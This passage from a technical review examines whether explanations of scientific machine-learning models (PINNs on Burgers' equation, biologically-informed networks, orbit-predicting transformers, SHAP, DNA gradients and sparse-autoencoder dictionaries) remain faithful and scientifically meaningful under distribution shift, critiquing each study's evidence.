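Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, tried to link physical quantities to layers of a PINN and then checked whether the links held at later times. They trained the PINN, which has 3,021 parameters, on Burgers' equation at times from 0 to 1. It has seven hidden layers that could be linked to a quantity, numbered from 0 (nearest the input) to 6.

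To link a quantity $q$ to a layer, they multiplied the layer's weights $W$ by $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive random number, and recorded the relative change:

$$S = \frac{|q(W') - q(W)|}{|q(W)| + \delta}$$

Here $W'$ stands for the altered weights, and $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Each trial picks the layer with the largest change. After 100 trials, the method maps the quantity to the layer picked most often.

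They did this for the velocity, its rates of change, two terms of the equation and the viscosity. The network doesn't output a viscosity, so for that they checked whether an effect on the output went in the direction physics predicts. They then repeated the procedure over four time windows and counted a mapping as stable if the winning layer was the same as for the full training range.

| Window | Output error | Average squared residual | Stable mappings | Average winning layer |
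|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training range (0 to 1) | 3.9% | 0.00019 | – | 5.71 |
| Late in training range (0.5 to 0.8) | 5.4% | 0.00010 | 2 of 7 | 3.00 |
| Across the boundary (0.5 to 1.5) | 5.9% | 0.028 | 2 of 7 | 2.43 |
| Beyond training range (1 to 2) | 31.8% | 0.33 | 1 of 7 | 2.29 |

Patkhedkar and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in time is associated with a drift towards earlier layers, which can appear before the output gets much worse. They acknowledge that the drift begins inside the training range, but by their numbers most of it happens there. The average winning layer falls by 3.43 in total, and about four fifths of that fall occurs between the full training range and its late window.

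This is clearer in the individual mappings. Each cell below shows the winning layer and, in brackets, its wins out of 100.

| Quantity | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viscosity $\nu$ | 5 (69) | 5 (67) | 5 (56) | 0 (73) |
| Velocity $u$ | 5 (35) | 5 (33) | 5 (30) | 5 (29) |
| $u_t$ | 6 (34) | 5 (23) | 1 (24) | 5 (25) |
| $u_x$ | 6 (23) | 1 (22) | 1 (24) | 1 (30) |
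| $u_{xx}$ | 6 (31) | 0 (26) | 0 (35) | 0 (35) |
| $u\,u_x$ | 6 (34) | 5 (26) | 5 (28) | 5 (28) |
| $\nu\,u_{xx}$ | 6 (31) | 0 (26) | 0 (35) | 0 (35) |

With the late training window as the baseline, six of the seven mappings are stable across the boundary, and six are stable beyond it. Leaving the training range therefore added very little to the changes already present in the late training window. The network may depend on different layers early and late because the fluid behaves differently at those times. If so, the new mappings are correct, and the mistake would be to apply a mapping averaged over the whole training range to one part of it.

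Many of the mappings are also weak. Apart from viscosity, the winning layers in the full training range won only 23 to 35 of 100 trials, where an even split between seven layers would give each about 14. A second set of 100 trials on the same window might well produce some different winners, but the experiment didn't include a repeat to measure this variation. The mapping for $u_t$ moves from layer 5 to layer 1 and back to 5, with 23 to 25 wins each time, which looks like a near tie. The seven mappings aren't independent either. Since $\nu$ is a constant, it practically cancels out of the relative change, so $u_{xx}$ and $\nu\,u_{xx}$ have to get the same result.

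Viscosity has by far the most consistent mapping, but changing its layer usually moved the output opposite to the direction physics predicts. Patkhedkar and colleagues treat this as an important failure and conclude that high sensitivity doesn't establish a physically valid link. The failure isn't very surprising, because the network was trained at only one viscosity, about 0.003, so nothing in training required any layer to act like a viscosity control. A PINN that takes viscosity as an input would be a fairer test.

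They also argue that output error and residuals may not be enough to detect internal changes. That's true of the late training window, where the residual is at its lowest although five of the seven mappings have changed. However, the residual is the better warning in the window across the boundary, where it is about 280 times higher than in the late training window while the number of stable mappings stays at two. Calculating the residual at new times requires no new measurements.

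The cause of the drift is unclear. Patkhedkar and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers may become less sensitive during extrapolation, leaving the earlier ones as the most sensitive. They would have to examine the activity of the nodes to find out.

A second experiment used a damped spring, whose position $x$ follows $m\ddot x + c\dot x + kx = 0$, where $m$ is the mass, $c$ the damping and $k$ the stiffness. The network's error was 1.1% in the training range, between times 0 and 1. Soon after time 1, its prediction stopped oscillating and settled near −1.19, while a real spring would come to rest at 0. Despite this complete failure of prediction, three of the six mappings were the same as before, a larger share than in the Burgers network's late training window, where the predictions were still good.

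Patkhedkar and colleagues report that the mappings for mass and damping "collapse to a shared early-layer tensor" beyond the training range, and interpret this as the network losing its ability to distinguish the two. But in their results, mass and damping also share a layer inside the training range. The shared layer was layer 1 inside the range (10 of 21 trials) and layer 0 beyond it (16 of 21). Both experiments used a single trained network, so we don't know whether retraining would give the same map.

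Extrapolating in time is only one kind of shift, and others may have different effects. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models designed to forecast many physical systems. The median error was 1.9 times that under familiar conditions when the change between successive frames was smaller or larger than in training, and 1.3 times when the starting conditions were simpler or more complex. Under some shifts, the error fell. They measured predictions, not explanations, but their results are a reason not to generalise from tests at later times to other shifts, such as a new starting state.

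### Recovering the terms of an equation

In the experiments above, researchers gave the network the whole equation. Biologists often know only an equation's general form and want the network to find the rest. Biologically-informed networks, which are trained to obey equations, can recover the missing terms, and those terms are then the explanation.

Crossley, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable mechanistic operator recovery with biologically-informed neural networks*, tested such networks on simulated data, so they knew the correct terms. Their equations all have the form

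$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big(D(u)\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} - u\,V(u)\Big) + u\,G(u)$$

If $u$ is the density of cells, $D$ describes how readily they spread out, $V$ how fast they drift in one direction, and $G$ how fast they multiply. One network learns $u(x,t)$, and a separate network learns each unknown term. Training adjusts them all together to minimise

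$$w_{\text{data}}L_{\text{data}} + w_{\text{PDE}}L_{\text{PDE}} + w_{\text{BC}}L_{\text{BC}}$$

where the three losses measure the misfit to the data, the residual of the equation, and any violation of the conditions at the edges of the region.

Crossley and colleagues then compare the learned solution, which the first network outputs, with a forward solution. To get the forward solution, they put the recovered terms back into the equation and solve it numerically from the learned starting state. The forward solution therefore depends on the recovered terms, while the learned solution can follow the data whatever those terms are.

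Crossley and colleagues varied the weight on the residual while keeping the weight on the data at 1. The true diffusion term was $D(u) = 3u^2$. With a residual weight of 0.0001, the learned solution fitted the data closely, but the recovered $D$ and the forward solution were clearly wrong. The weighted residual was more than a thousand times smaller than the data loss throughout training, so training barely constrained $D$. With a weight of 1,000, both the learned and forward solutions were poor. Weights of about 0.1 to 1 gave the best results.

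A network's output can satisfy the equation exactly and still not determine $D$. If diffusion is the only process and the density $u$ is constant in space and time, all its derivatives are zero, so the residual is zero for any value of $D$.

A good fit also hid errors in other experiments. With diffusion, drift and growth all present, the learned solution was accurate throughout, but the forward solution was wrong in places where the true density was zero. The recovered drift and growth terms were least accurate near $u=0$. In a test with constant diffusion and a curved drift term, the recovered drift had roughly the right shape at middling densities but deviated from the true term near the ends of the density range. Crossley and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of network sizes for the two terms, and larger networks did not reliably help.

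Crossley and colleagues' experiment with plain diffusion is the closest to a test of distribution shift. The true $D$ was 0.5 at every density. The recovered $D$ was close to this for densities between about 0.4 and 0.6, which they say is roughly the range of the data. Outside that range it varied widely, even though the forward solution remained accurate. Measuring at five times as many locations improved the estimate, but it remained comparatively uncertain outside the range. They advise scientists to treat a recovered term as unreliable beyond the densities observed.

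However, their own formula gives densities from 0 to 1 at the first measurement, narrowing to between 0.42 and 0.58 only by the last. More than half of the measurements therefore lie outside 0.4 to 0.6, though these are spread over a range four times as wide. The recovered $D$ was thus unreliable even at densities included in the training data. The experiment doesn't test densities absent from that data, where scientific agreement would probably be even worse.

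This experiment also shows a weakness in using the forward solution as a check. The solution starts from the same state as the data, so it mostly passes through densities that the data cover. Suppose tumours of size $u$ grow at a rate of $r\,u(1-u/K)$, and no tumour in the data is larger than 1. Per unit of size, a tumour of size 1 grows at $0.99r$ if $K=100$ and at $0.999r$ if $K=1000$, so both versions would pass the check. At size 50 the rates are $0.5r$ and $0.95r$, so the second version predicts almost twice as much growth as the first. A researcher could tell them apart only by solving forward from a larger tumour and comparing the result with new measurements.

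For real data, where nobody knows the true terms, Crossley and colleagues recommend several checks:

- Watch the loss on held-out data during training. If it starts to rise, the network is probably fitting noise.
- Compare the forward solution with both the data and the learned solution.
- Retrain from different random starting weights and see whether the recovered terms agree.
- Interpret each term mainly over the range of values observed.

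They also recommend moderately sized networks, and a weight on the data at least as large as the weight on the residual.

The last check on the list is the most useful under shift, though it shows only where a term lacks support, not whether the term is wrong there. Agreement between retrained networks is weaker evidence, since P-NET's importance scores were reproducible even when the labels were meaningless. The experiments were also easier than most real problems, because the data were simulated in one dimension and Crossley and colleagues specified for the networks which of the three processes were present. A biologist who doesn't know whether cells drift could end up with a diffusion term that absorbs the effects of drift.

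### Force laws recovered from orbit models

Some models learn from data that follow an equation without being given it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity, by which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

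Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to output the size of the gravitational force, using about 10,000 solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's outputs for five random samples of solar systems. The search returned a different wrong formula for each sample. One of them, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, doesn't include the distance. When they applied the same search to a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and that gave another wrong law, $m_1/e^{r}$.

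Some of these results are relevant to distribution shift only by analogy. Vafa and colleagues drew the solar systems at random from much the same distributions as the original training data, so the disagreement between the five formulas is a failure of stability and scientific agreement on familiar data.

The faithfulness of the formulas is also doubtful. Three of the five have the form $\cos(\cos(\cdot))$ or $\cos(\sin(\cdot))$, which lies between 0.54 and 1 whatever the masses are. The simulated orbits range in size from 0.3 to 42 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the true force changes by a factor of nearly 20,000 over that range. Such formulas may be poor summaries of erratic outputs rather than laws that the model applies. The comparison with the simple model shows that the search can find Newton's law when the outputs follow it, but it doesn't show that the search describes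 outputs well when they follow no simple law. The evidence that the model's forces aren't Newtonian is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses a different law for each sample.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), replying to Vafa and colleagues, traces part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began training with an unrelated random code for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to recover the coordinates from the trained model's codes, the $R^2$ was only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as blurred clusters. A model that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate $1/r^2$.

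Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the model could use. Newton's law requires only the last two, because these give the planet's position and velocity. The researchers tested how well a linear formula could recover the force and the shape of the elliptical orbit from the network's internal activity.

| Past positions available | Force ($R^2$) | Ellipse ($R^2$) |
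|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given 100 positions apparently fits an ellipse to the path so far and continues it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. It also predicts more accurately than the model given two positions, so a scientist choosing by accuracy would pick the model that represents forces less precisely.

A high $R^2$ shows that a quantity can be read from the network's activity, but the predictions may not depend on it. The method also works only for quantities the researcher already thinks to look for, which seriously limits its use for discovering unknown laws.

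Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would extrapolate far better than one that fits ellipses, but they don't test this. All their training orbits were ellipses. A comet that passes the Sun once and never returns obeys the same law of gravity but follows a hyperbola, so there is no ellipse to fit. Running both models on such paths would show which predicts better. Reading the force from their activity again would show whether the representation found on familiar orbits remains.

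## Why can an explanation fail where the prediction is still right?

After a shift in the data, a model may depend on the wrong feature and still predict correctly because its output falls on the correct side of a threshold. Spurious features and ambiguous training data can both cause this dependence, and even a faithful explanation will then disagree with the science. In other cases, the model may be sound but the explanation method unreliable. Assumptions built into the method, or internal features fitted to old data, can make the explanation less faithful to the model.

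### Reliance on a spurious feature

Suppose two measurements, $a$ and $b$, are each +1 or −1 and are equal for every patient in the training hospitals. Only $a$ causes the disease, which is present when $a$ is +1. The model is

$$f = 0.6a + 0.4b$$

and it predicts disease when $f$ is positive. At a new hospital, $b$ is always the opposite of $a$. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give these scores for a patient with the disease:

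| Patient | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | $f$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospital ($a=1$, $b=1$) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Correct |
| New hospital ($a=1$, $b=-1$) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | Correct |

The model is right about every patient at both hospitals, but at the new one $b$ counts against the correct answer. The explanation is faithful in both rows because it describes exactly what the model computes. It also conflicts with the science in both rows because $b$ causes nothing, so the shift exposed an error that was already there.

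Some scores would still fall. The share of the attribution that points towards the correct answer drops from 100% to 60%, but the share that goes to the true cause, ignoring signs, is 60% at both hospitals.

If this mechanism is at work, faithfulness should hold steady, and anyone who knows the true causes could find the error in familiar data. Sundar and Colwell's results fit, since their models predicted binding well without learning the correct rule, with no shift in the data. Li and colleagues' urban-land explanations would also fit, since they agreed least with the reference in the region where prediction error was smallest, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

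Pathology offers a realistic candidate for $b$. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tests large pretrained models on tissue slides from several scanners and finds that they still suffer from scanner bias, in which a model's output for the same tissue varies with the machine. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) suggests a simple form for the effect. When the paper plots one model's internal features in two dimensions, each scanner's slides form a cloud of similar shape in a different position. If $t$ is the part of the features that comes from the tissue and $s$ is the scanner's offset, a linear classifier with weights $w$ computes

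$$w\cdot(t+s) = w\cdot t + w\cdot s$$

The scanner adds the same amount to every slide. Predictions stay correct as long as that amount is too small to reverse the tissue's contribution, just as $b$ was too small to reverse $a$. This description is based on one model and one staining protocol, so the real effect may be less regular. Both papers examine the models' outputs and features, not the reliability of attributions.

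A spurious feature can also look biologically plausible. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines Geneformer, a model trained on gene expression in single cells. Of 82,525 internal features, 52.4% matched at least one entry in five biological databases, yet the paper concludes that the features contain little information about which genes regulate which. A scientist who checked only for matches with known pathways could mistake genes that are active together for genes that regulate one another. That mistake would matter in a cell type where those genes are no longer active together.

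### Training data that leave the choice open

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 were arbitrary. Any model of the form

$$f_w = wa + (1-w)b$$

gives the same output at the old hospitals, where $a = b$. At the new one, $f_w = (2w-1)a$, which has the right sign whenever $w$ is above 0.5. Models with $w$ equal to 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are therefore perfectly accurate at both hospitals, although for a diseased patient at the new one they give $b$ scores of −0.4, −0.2 and 0. Accuracy can't separate them in either place. The size of their outputs can, but only at the new hospital, where it is 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

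Researchers call this underdetermination, or underspecification. It can occur even without a spurious feature. If $a$ and $b$ both caused the disease, we still couldn't tell from the old data how much each contributed.

Underdetermination predicts that equally accurate models will have different explanations even on familiar data, and that their outputs will diverge on data where the features differ. The retrained P-NET and DTox networks support the first prediction. However, training can hide the ambiguity by resolving it the same way every time. For example, a penalty on squared weights adds $w^2 + (1-w)^2$ to the loss, which is smallest at $w = 0.5$. Models retrained with this penalty would agree perfectly, but they would all give half the credit to a feature with no causal effect and output 0 for every patient at the new hospital.

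Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, examines the second prediction. Her subject is models that scientists use as measuring instruments, treating the output as a reading of some quantity rather than as a guess at a label. She calls a measurement stable if any two models that the same training procedure could legitimately have produced, $m_1$ and $m_2$, agree on the same observation $o$ in every context $c$ where the quantity keeps its meaning:

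$$m_1(o,c) \approx m_2(o,c)$$

Ordinary robustness means that a single model's output stays about the same when its input changes slightly, $m(x) \approx m(x+\delta)$. Two models can each be robust in this sense and still disagree with each other.

She used a public air-quality data set to train two linear models that infer temperature from absolute humidity, relative humidity and gas-sensor readings. Model A used the sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, while model B used those for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. She trained both on the first 60% of the record, skipped the next 20% and tested on the last 20%, by which time the sensors' behaviour was expected to have changed.

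The two models performed about equally well on the usual tests. Their errors were comparable in both periods and grew similarly when she added noise to the inputs, and their confidence intervals were about equally well calibrated. But in the later period, the difference between their predictions varied systematically with the true temperature, which random noise wouldn't cause.

Žliobaitė chose the sensors so that both models would predict well from different inputs, so the experiment shows that such disagreement can happen but doesn't measure how often. She also plots the disagreement only for the later period, not for the training period, so we can't tell how much of it the shift caused. Some could have existed before the shift, because in a least-squares regression, predictions for the training data rise on average by only $R^2$ degrees for each degree of true temperature. If $R^2$ were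 0.95 for model A and 0.90 for model B, the gap between their predictions would change by 0.05 degrees per degree of true temperature.

She concludes that when two such models disagree, the measurement itself isn't well defined, and neither model is simply the worse one. Her example may not be the best case for this. Absolute and relative humidity together nearly determine the temperature, because relative humidity compares the water vapour in the air with the most it can hold at that temperature. The relation is curved, so a linear model can only approximate it, and the two models may be using the gas sensor readings to correct the error in different ways. A more flexible model might remove much of the disagreement.

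A faithful explanation of model A includes carbon monoxide and leaves out hydrocarbons, and the reverse is true of model B. Žliobaitė argues that explanations applied after training are meaningful only to the extent that the underlying measurements are stable. That is too strong if it covers every use of an explanation, since an engineer could use a faithful explanation of model A to find a faulty sensor. But it is right about the use that matters to most scientists, which is learning about the system being modeled. If an equally good model would have given a different explanation, neither explanation alone is good evidence about the atmosphere.

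### Assumptions inside the explanation method

An explanation method can also give a wrong account of a model because the method depends on the training data. The two-feature example shows this with SHAP, which calculates its expected predictions from a chosen group of patients.

Take the model $f = 0.6a + 0.4b$ and compute the expectations from the old hospitals, where either feature reveals the other. For a new patient with $a=1$ and $b=-1$, knowing only $a$ gives an expected output of 1, knowing only $b$ gives −1, and knowing both gives 0.2. Averaging over the two orders of revealing them,

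$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\big[(1-0) + (0.2+1)\big] = 1.1, \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac12\big[(-1-0) + (0.2-1)\big] = -0.9$$

| Scores of $a$ and $b$ | Old patient (1, 1) | New patient (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model computes | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and −0.4 |
| SHAP, old hospitals' statistics | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.1 and −0.9 |
| SHAP, new hospital's statistics | – | 0.1 and 0.1 |

The error on each feature grows from 0.1 to 0.5 while the prediction stays correct, so the shift does reduce faithfulness here. Switching to the new hospital's statistics leaves the error at 0.5 per feature and makes $b$ appear to support the correct answer. Treating the two features as independent would give exactly the right scores for this linear model. But that version of SHAP runs the model on combinations of $a$ and $b$ that never occurred in the old hospitals' data, and with a more complex model the results could be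 arbitrary.

Gradients have a similar problem because they describe how the output would change if the input moved slightly in any direction, including directions in which the data never vary. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, traced part of the noise in DNA attributions to this problem. A DNA model represents each position with four numbers, 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. These numbers always add up to 1, so all real sequences lie on a flat surface inside a larger space. Training doesn't constrain the model's behavior off that surface.

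Suppose the gradient at one position is 1 for A, −1 for C, and 0 for G and T. Now add the term $5(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$ to the model. It is zero for every possible DNA sequence, so no prediction changes, but the gradient becomes 6, 4, 5 and 5. A position that mattered a little now seems to matter a great deal. The correction that Majdandzic and colleagues propose is to subtract the average over the four letters:

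$$G_a^{\text{corrected}} = G_a - \tfrac14\sum_{k} G_k$$

This removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface. In the example, the average is 5, and subtracting it restores 1, −1, 0 and 0.

Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the surface at each position. The angle exceeded 30° at about 20–40% of positions, 45° at 10–20% and 60° at 5–15%. A gradient pointing in a random direction would exceed those angles about 39%, 18% and 6% of the time, so by this count the alignment is hardly better than chance, although they describe the learned functions as mostly aligned with the surface. Most positions in a sequence may have no effect on the prediction, in which case their gradients would be almost entirely noise.

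They tested the correction on synthetic sequences with planted motifs, training each of several networks 50 times. The correction consistently brought the attributions closer to the planted motifs for input gradients, integrated gradients and two related methods. The correct attributions are unknown for real protein-binding data, so they used the average attribution of 50 networks as a stand-in. Comparing against that average can't detect an error that all 50 networks share.

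The choice of reference input also matters. Majdandzic and colleagues computed integrated gradients from a reference of all zeros, which isn't a DNA sequence. Every point on the line from that reference to the real sequence is off the surface except the last. Using a shuffled copy of the sequence as the reference keeps the line on the surface, although it still passes through mixtures of letters that no genome contains. In silico mutagenesis avoids the problem because it runs the model only on real letters.

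None of this required a shift, since the test sequences came from the same source as the training sequences. DNA from another species also lies on the surface, so there is no obvious reason for this particular noise to be worse for that DNA. But the model may still behave arbitrarily on parts of the surface far from any training sequence, and subtracting the average can't fix that.

Removing an unsupported direction from a gradient is safe only if new data cannot move in that direction. DNA sequences never leave the surface, so the correction is safe for them. In the two-feature example, the old patients all lie on the line $a = b$, but the new patients do not. The same kind of correction would change the gradient from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), which implies an output of $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ for the new patients. The model's actual output for them is 0.2, which comes entirely from the part of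 the gradient that the correction would remove.

### Internal features that miss new activity

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from familiar data, so it may have no good features for the directions a model's activity takes on new data. Suppose the model's internal activity is $(a, b)$. At the old hospitals, a single feature, the direction $(1,1)$, describes this activity perfectly. At the new hospital, the activity is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, which has no component in that direction. The autoencoder would show no active features for these patients, even though the model classifies all of them correctly.

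*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, by Lim, Kim and colleagues, turns this idea into a quantity they call the faithfulness gap. Let $h$ be the model's activity, a list of $d$ numbers, and let $M = E[hh^\top]$. The eigenvectors of $M$ are the main directions of the activity, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ give the average squared activity along each. The team keeps the strongest $r$ directions and writes $\Pi$ for the projection onto them, which discards everything else. They do the same for the dictionary, the autoencoder's collection of feature directions. The gap is the distance between the two projections:

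$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

They prove two bounds. If the dictionary matches the old activity exactly, the gap can't be large unless the activity has changed a lot:

$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{old}}}\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}} \rVert_F$$

Here $\gamma$ is the difference between the $r$-th eigenvalue and the next. The other bound links the gap to the loss $L$, the average squared activity that a projection discards:

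$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dict}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\Delta^2$$

The middle term is the excess loss, the part that a better dictionary of the same size could avoid.

We can check this by hand in two dimensions. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, we keep one direction, and the shift rotates the activity by 30°. The gap is then $\sqrt2\,\sin 30° \approx 0.71$. Keeping the old direction discards 1.75 of the 5 units of squared activity, while keeping the best direction would discard 1, so the excess loss is 0.75. With only two dimensions, $\gamma_{\text{new}}$ and $\lambda_1 - \lambda_d$ are both 3, so the lower and upper bounds on the excess loss both equal $\tfrac32 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. The bound on the gap itself is too loose to rule anything out here, because it is 1.41, the largest gap that two lines can have.

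In a real network, the bounds on the excess loss can also be far apart. The 64th and 65th eigenvalues may be nearly equal, which makes the lower bound almost zero, while the largest and smallest eigenvalues may differ greatly, which makes the upper bound large.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about what the gap measures. First, the team describes the strongest directions as the ones the model actively uses, but a direction could vary a great deal without affecting the prediction. Second, a real dictionary has far more features than the activity has dimensions. The one for GPT-2, a small language model, has 24,576 features for 768 dimensions, so it may describe activity outside its own 64 strongest directions. In the measurements on real models, the gap takes only those 64 into account.

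In those measurements, the gap was sometimes large even without a shift. The maximum gap for 64 directions is 11.31, and two random sets of 64 would be about 10.8 apart. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the gap was already 9.76 on familiar text, compared with 9.75 on newer web pages and about 11 on financial filings and on prompts designed to induce false answers. Because this gap had little room to grow, the shift had a clearer effect on transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of one block of the network from its input. For GPT-2's transcoder, the gap rose from 5.89 on familiar text to 6.17 on newer web pages, 9.79 on financial filings and 9.97 on the prompts designed to induce false answers.

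### Rotating and refitting the dictionary

Lim and colleagues repair a dictionary in two steps, using about 2,000 samples of the model's activity on new text. They first rotate the dictionary so that its main directions match those of the new activity, choosing the rotation that changes it least. They then refit the feature directions with a penalised regression, so that they reconstruct the new activity well while staying close to the rotated version. They don't change the part that decides which features are active. Not counting the search for good settings, the calculation took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, a larger language model, whereas training new dictionaries took about 39 minutes and four hours, respectively.

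They judged faithfulness mainly by removing the 32 most important features from the dictionary's reconstruction and recording how far the model's score for the target word fell, as a share of the effect of removing every feature. Higher is better, and values above 1 are possible because some of the remaining features push the other way. These are the results for transcoders:

| Model | Dictionary | Familiar text | Newer web pages | Financial filings | Misleading prompts |
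|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Original | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| GPT-2 | Repaired | 1.109 | 1.494 | 1.618 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Original | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Repaired | 0.820 | 1.354 | 1.652 | 1.693 |

The paper states that explanations generally don't remain faithful under shift. Yet with the original dictionary, five of the six scores on shifted text are higher than the score on familiar text, and only GPT-2's score on the misleading prompts is lower. As with Chrysostomou and Aletras's reviews, a higher raw score doesn't prove that faithfulness improved, because the table has no baseline for a random choice of features, but it isn't evidence that faithfulness fell either.

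The repair raised every score, including those on familiar text, so part of what it corrects is unrelated to any obvious shift. The team also chose the repair's settings separately for each kind of text, partly by using the same score on other samples, which may make the gains look larger than they are. In a test of a public sparse autoencoder for the larger model Llama-3.1-8B, the repair raised the score on the misleading prompts only from 0.789 to 0.794.

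A smaller gap also does not guarantee a more faithful explanation. For GPT-2 on the misleading prompts, rotation alone closed the gap but lowered the faithfulness score. Refitting alone left a gap of 5.88 but raised the score to 0.85. Using both steps left a gap of 1.59 and gave the best score, 0.96.

A more basic limit is that the repair can't recover anything the features don't respond to, because it leaves feature detection unchanged. In the example with activity $(1,-1)$, the only feature stays at zero, so no rotation of its direction will make it describe the new patients. Lim and colleagues list adapting the detection step as future work.

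Changing a feature's direction could also change what the feature means. To check this, the team chose features that were linked to nationalities, first names and professions on familiar text, and compared their effects on new prompts before and after the repair. The direction of the effect stayed the same in 93 to 96% of cases. This is reassuring for these three concepts, but they are much easier to name than a protein's folding pattern or a cell's regulatory state.

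### Do protein and DNA models have the same problem?

Other work on language and image models gives mixed evidence that learned features miss new activity. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder needs more features to describe unfamiliar text and often reconstructs it less accurately. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), features that detect whether a question is answerable worked much better on some new data sets than on others. Combining more features improved detection on familiar data but not on new data. But *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) finds that autoencoder features classified unfamiliar images better than the original activity did, except in one type of network. Accurate classification doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, but features that missed most of what is new probably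 wouldn't classify unfamiliar images this well.

Features can also be wrong from the start. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features. Three kinds explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally be considered a reasonable fit, but recovered almost none of the true features. One of them recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

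Nobody appears to have measured the faithfulness gap in a protein or DNA model, or compared how faithful such a model's internal features are before and after a shift. Researchers have mostly checked these features on familiar kinds of data. In *RumiFold* (2026), an autoencoder for a protein model left 9% of the variance unexplained on held-out proteins of the same kind as those in its training data. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) trained an autoencoder on activity from the human reference genome and compared its features with known binding sites on human chromosome 14.

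*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) tested unfamiliar protein variants, such as those with changes at positions not seen in training. Predictions from autoencoder features beat those from the underlying protein model, ESM2, in 58% of cases, and they failed where ESM2 did poorly. This shows that the features stay useful for prediction, but they could still leave out much of what ESM2 uses.

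There is good reason to expect the activity to move. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that the main direction in the ESM models' internal activity runs from well-modelled cellular proteins, through viral proteins, to random sequences. Viral proteins, which are rare in the training data, would make a convenient test because researchers could compute the gap for cellular and viral proteins with the same dictionary, then remove the top features for each and compare the effects on the model's predictions.

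*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages (viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome), comes closest to a test in genomics. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 had found an autoencoder feature associated with prophages across many kinds of bacteria and their relatives. *LAMBDA* applied this feature to its test genomes. In some, the feature was active in the right regions, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activity. So a name that suits a feature in one genome may not suit it in another. But the comparison doesn't separate genomes that resemble the autoencoder's training data from those that don't, and a trained classifier would probably beat a single feature on familiar genomes too.

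## What may a scientist conclude from an explanation, and what should be checked first?

A faithful explanation supports conclusions about the model. It can also suggest a hypothesis about the tumour, cell or climate that the model predicts, but testing that hypothesis requires evidence from outside the model. Good predictions on unfamiliar data help because they rule out some, but not all, of the ways a model can be right for the wrong reason.

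### Why accuracy and faithfulness aren't enough

Suppose a network accurately predicts which tumours will spread, and a faithful explanation shows that its predictions depend mainly on gene A. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a scientist can't conclude from this that gene A makes tumours spread, however accurate the network or faithful the explanation.

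They describe a chain of approximations:

$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

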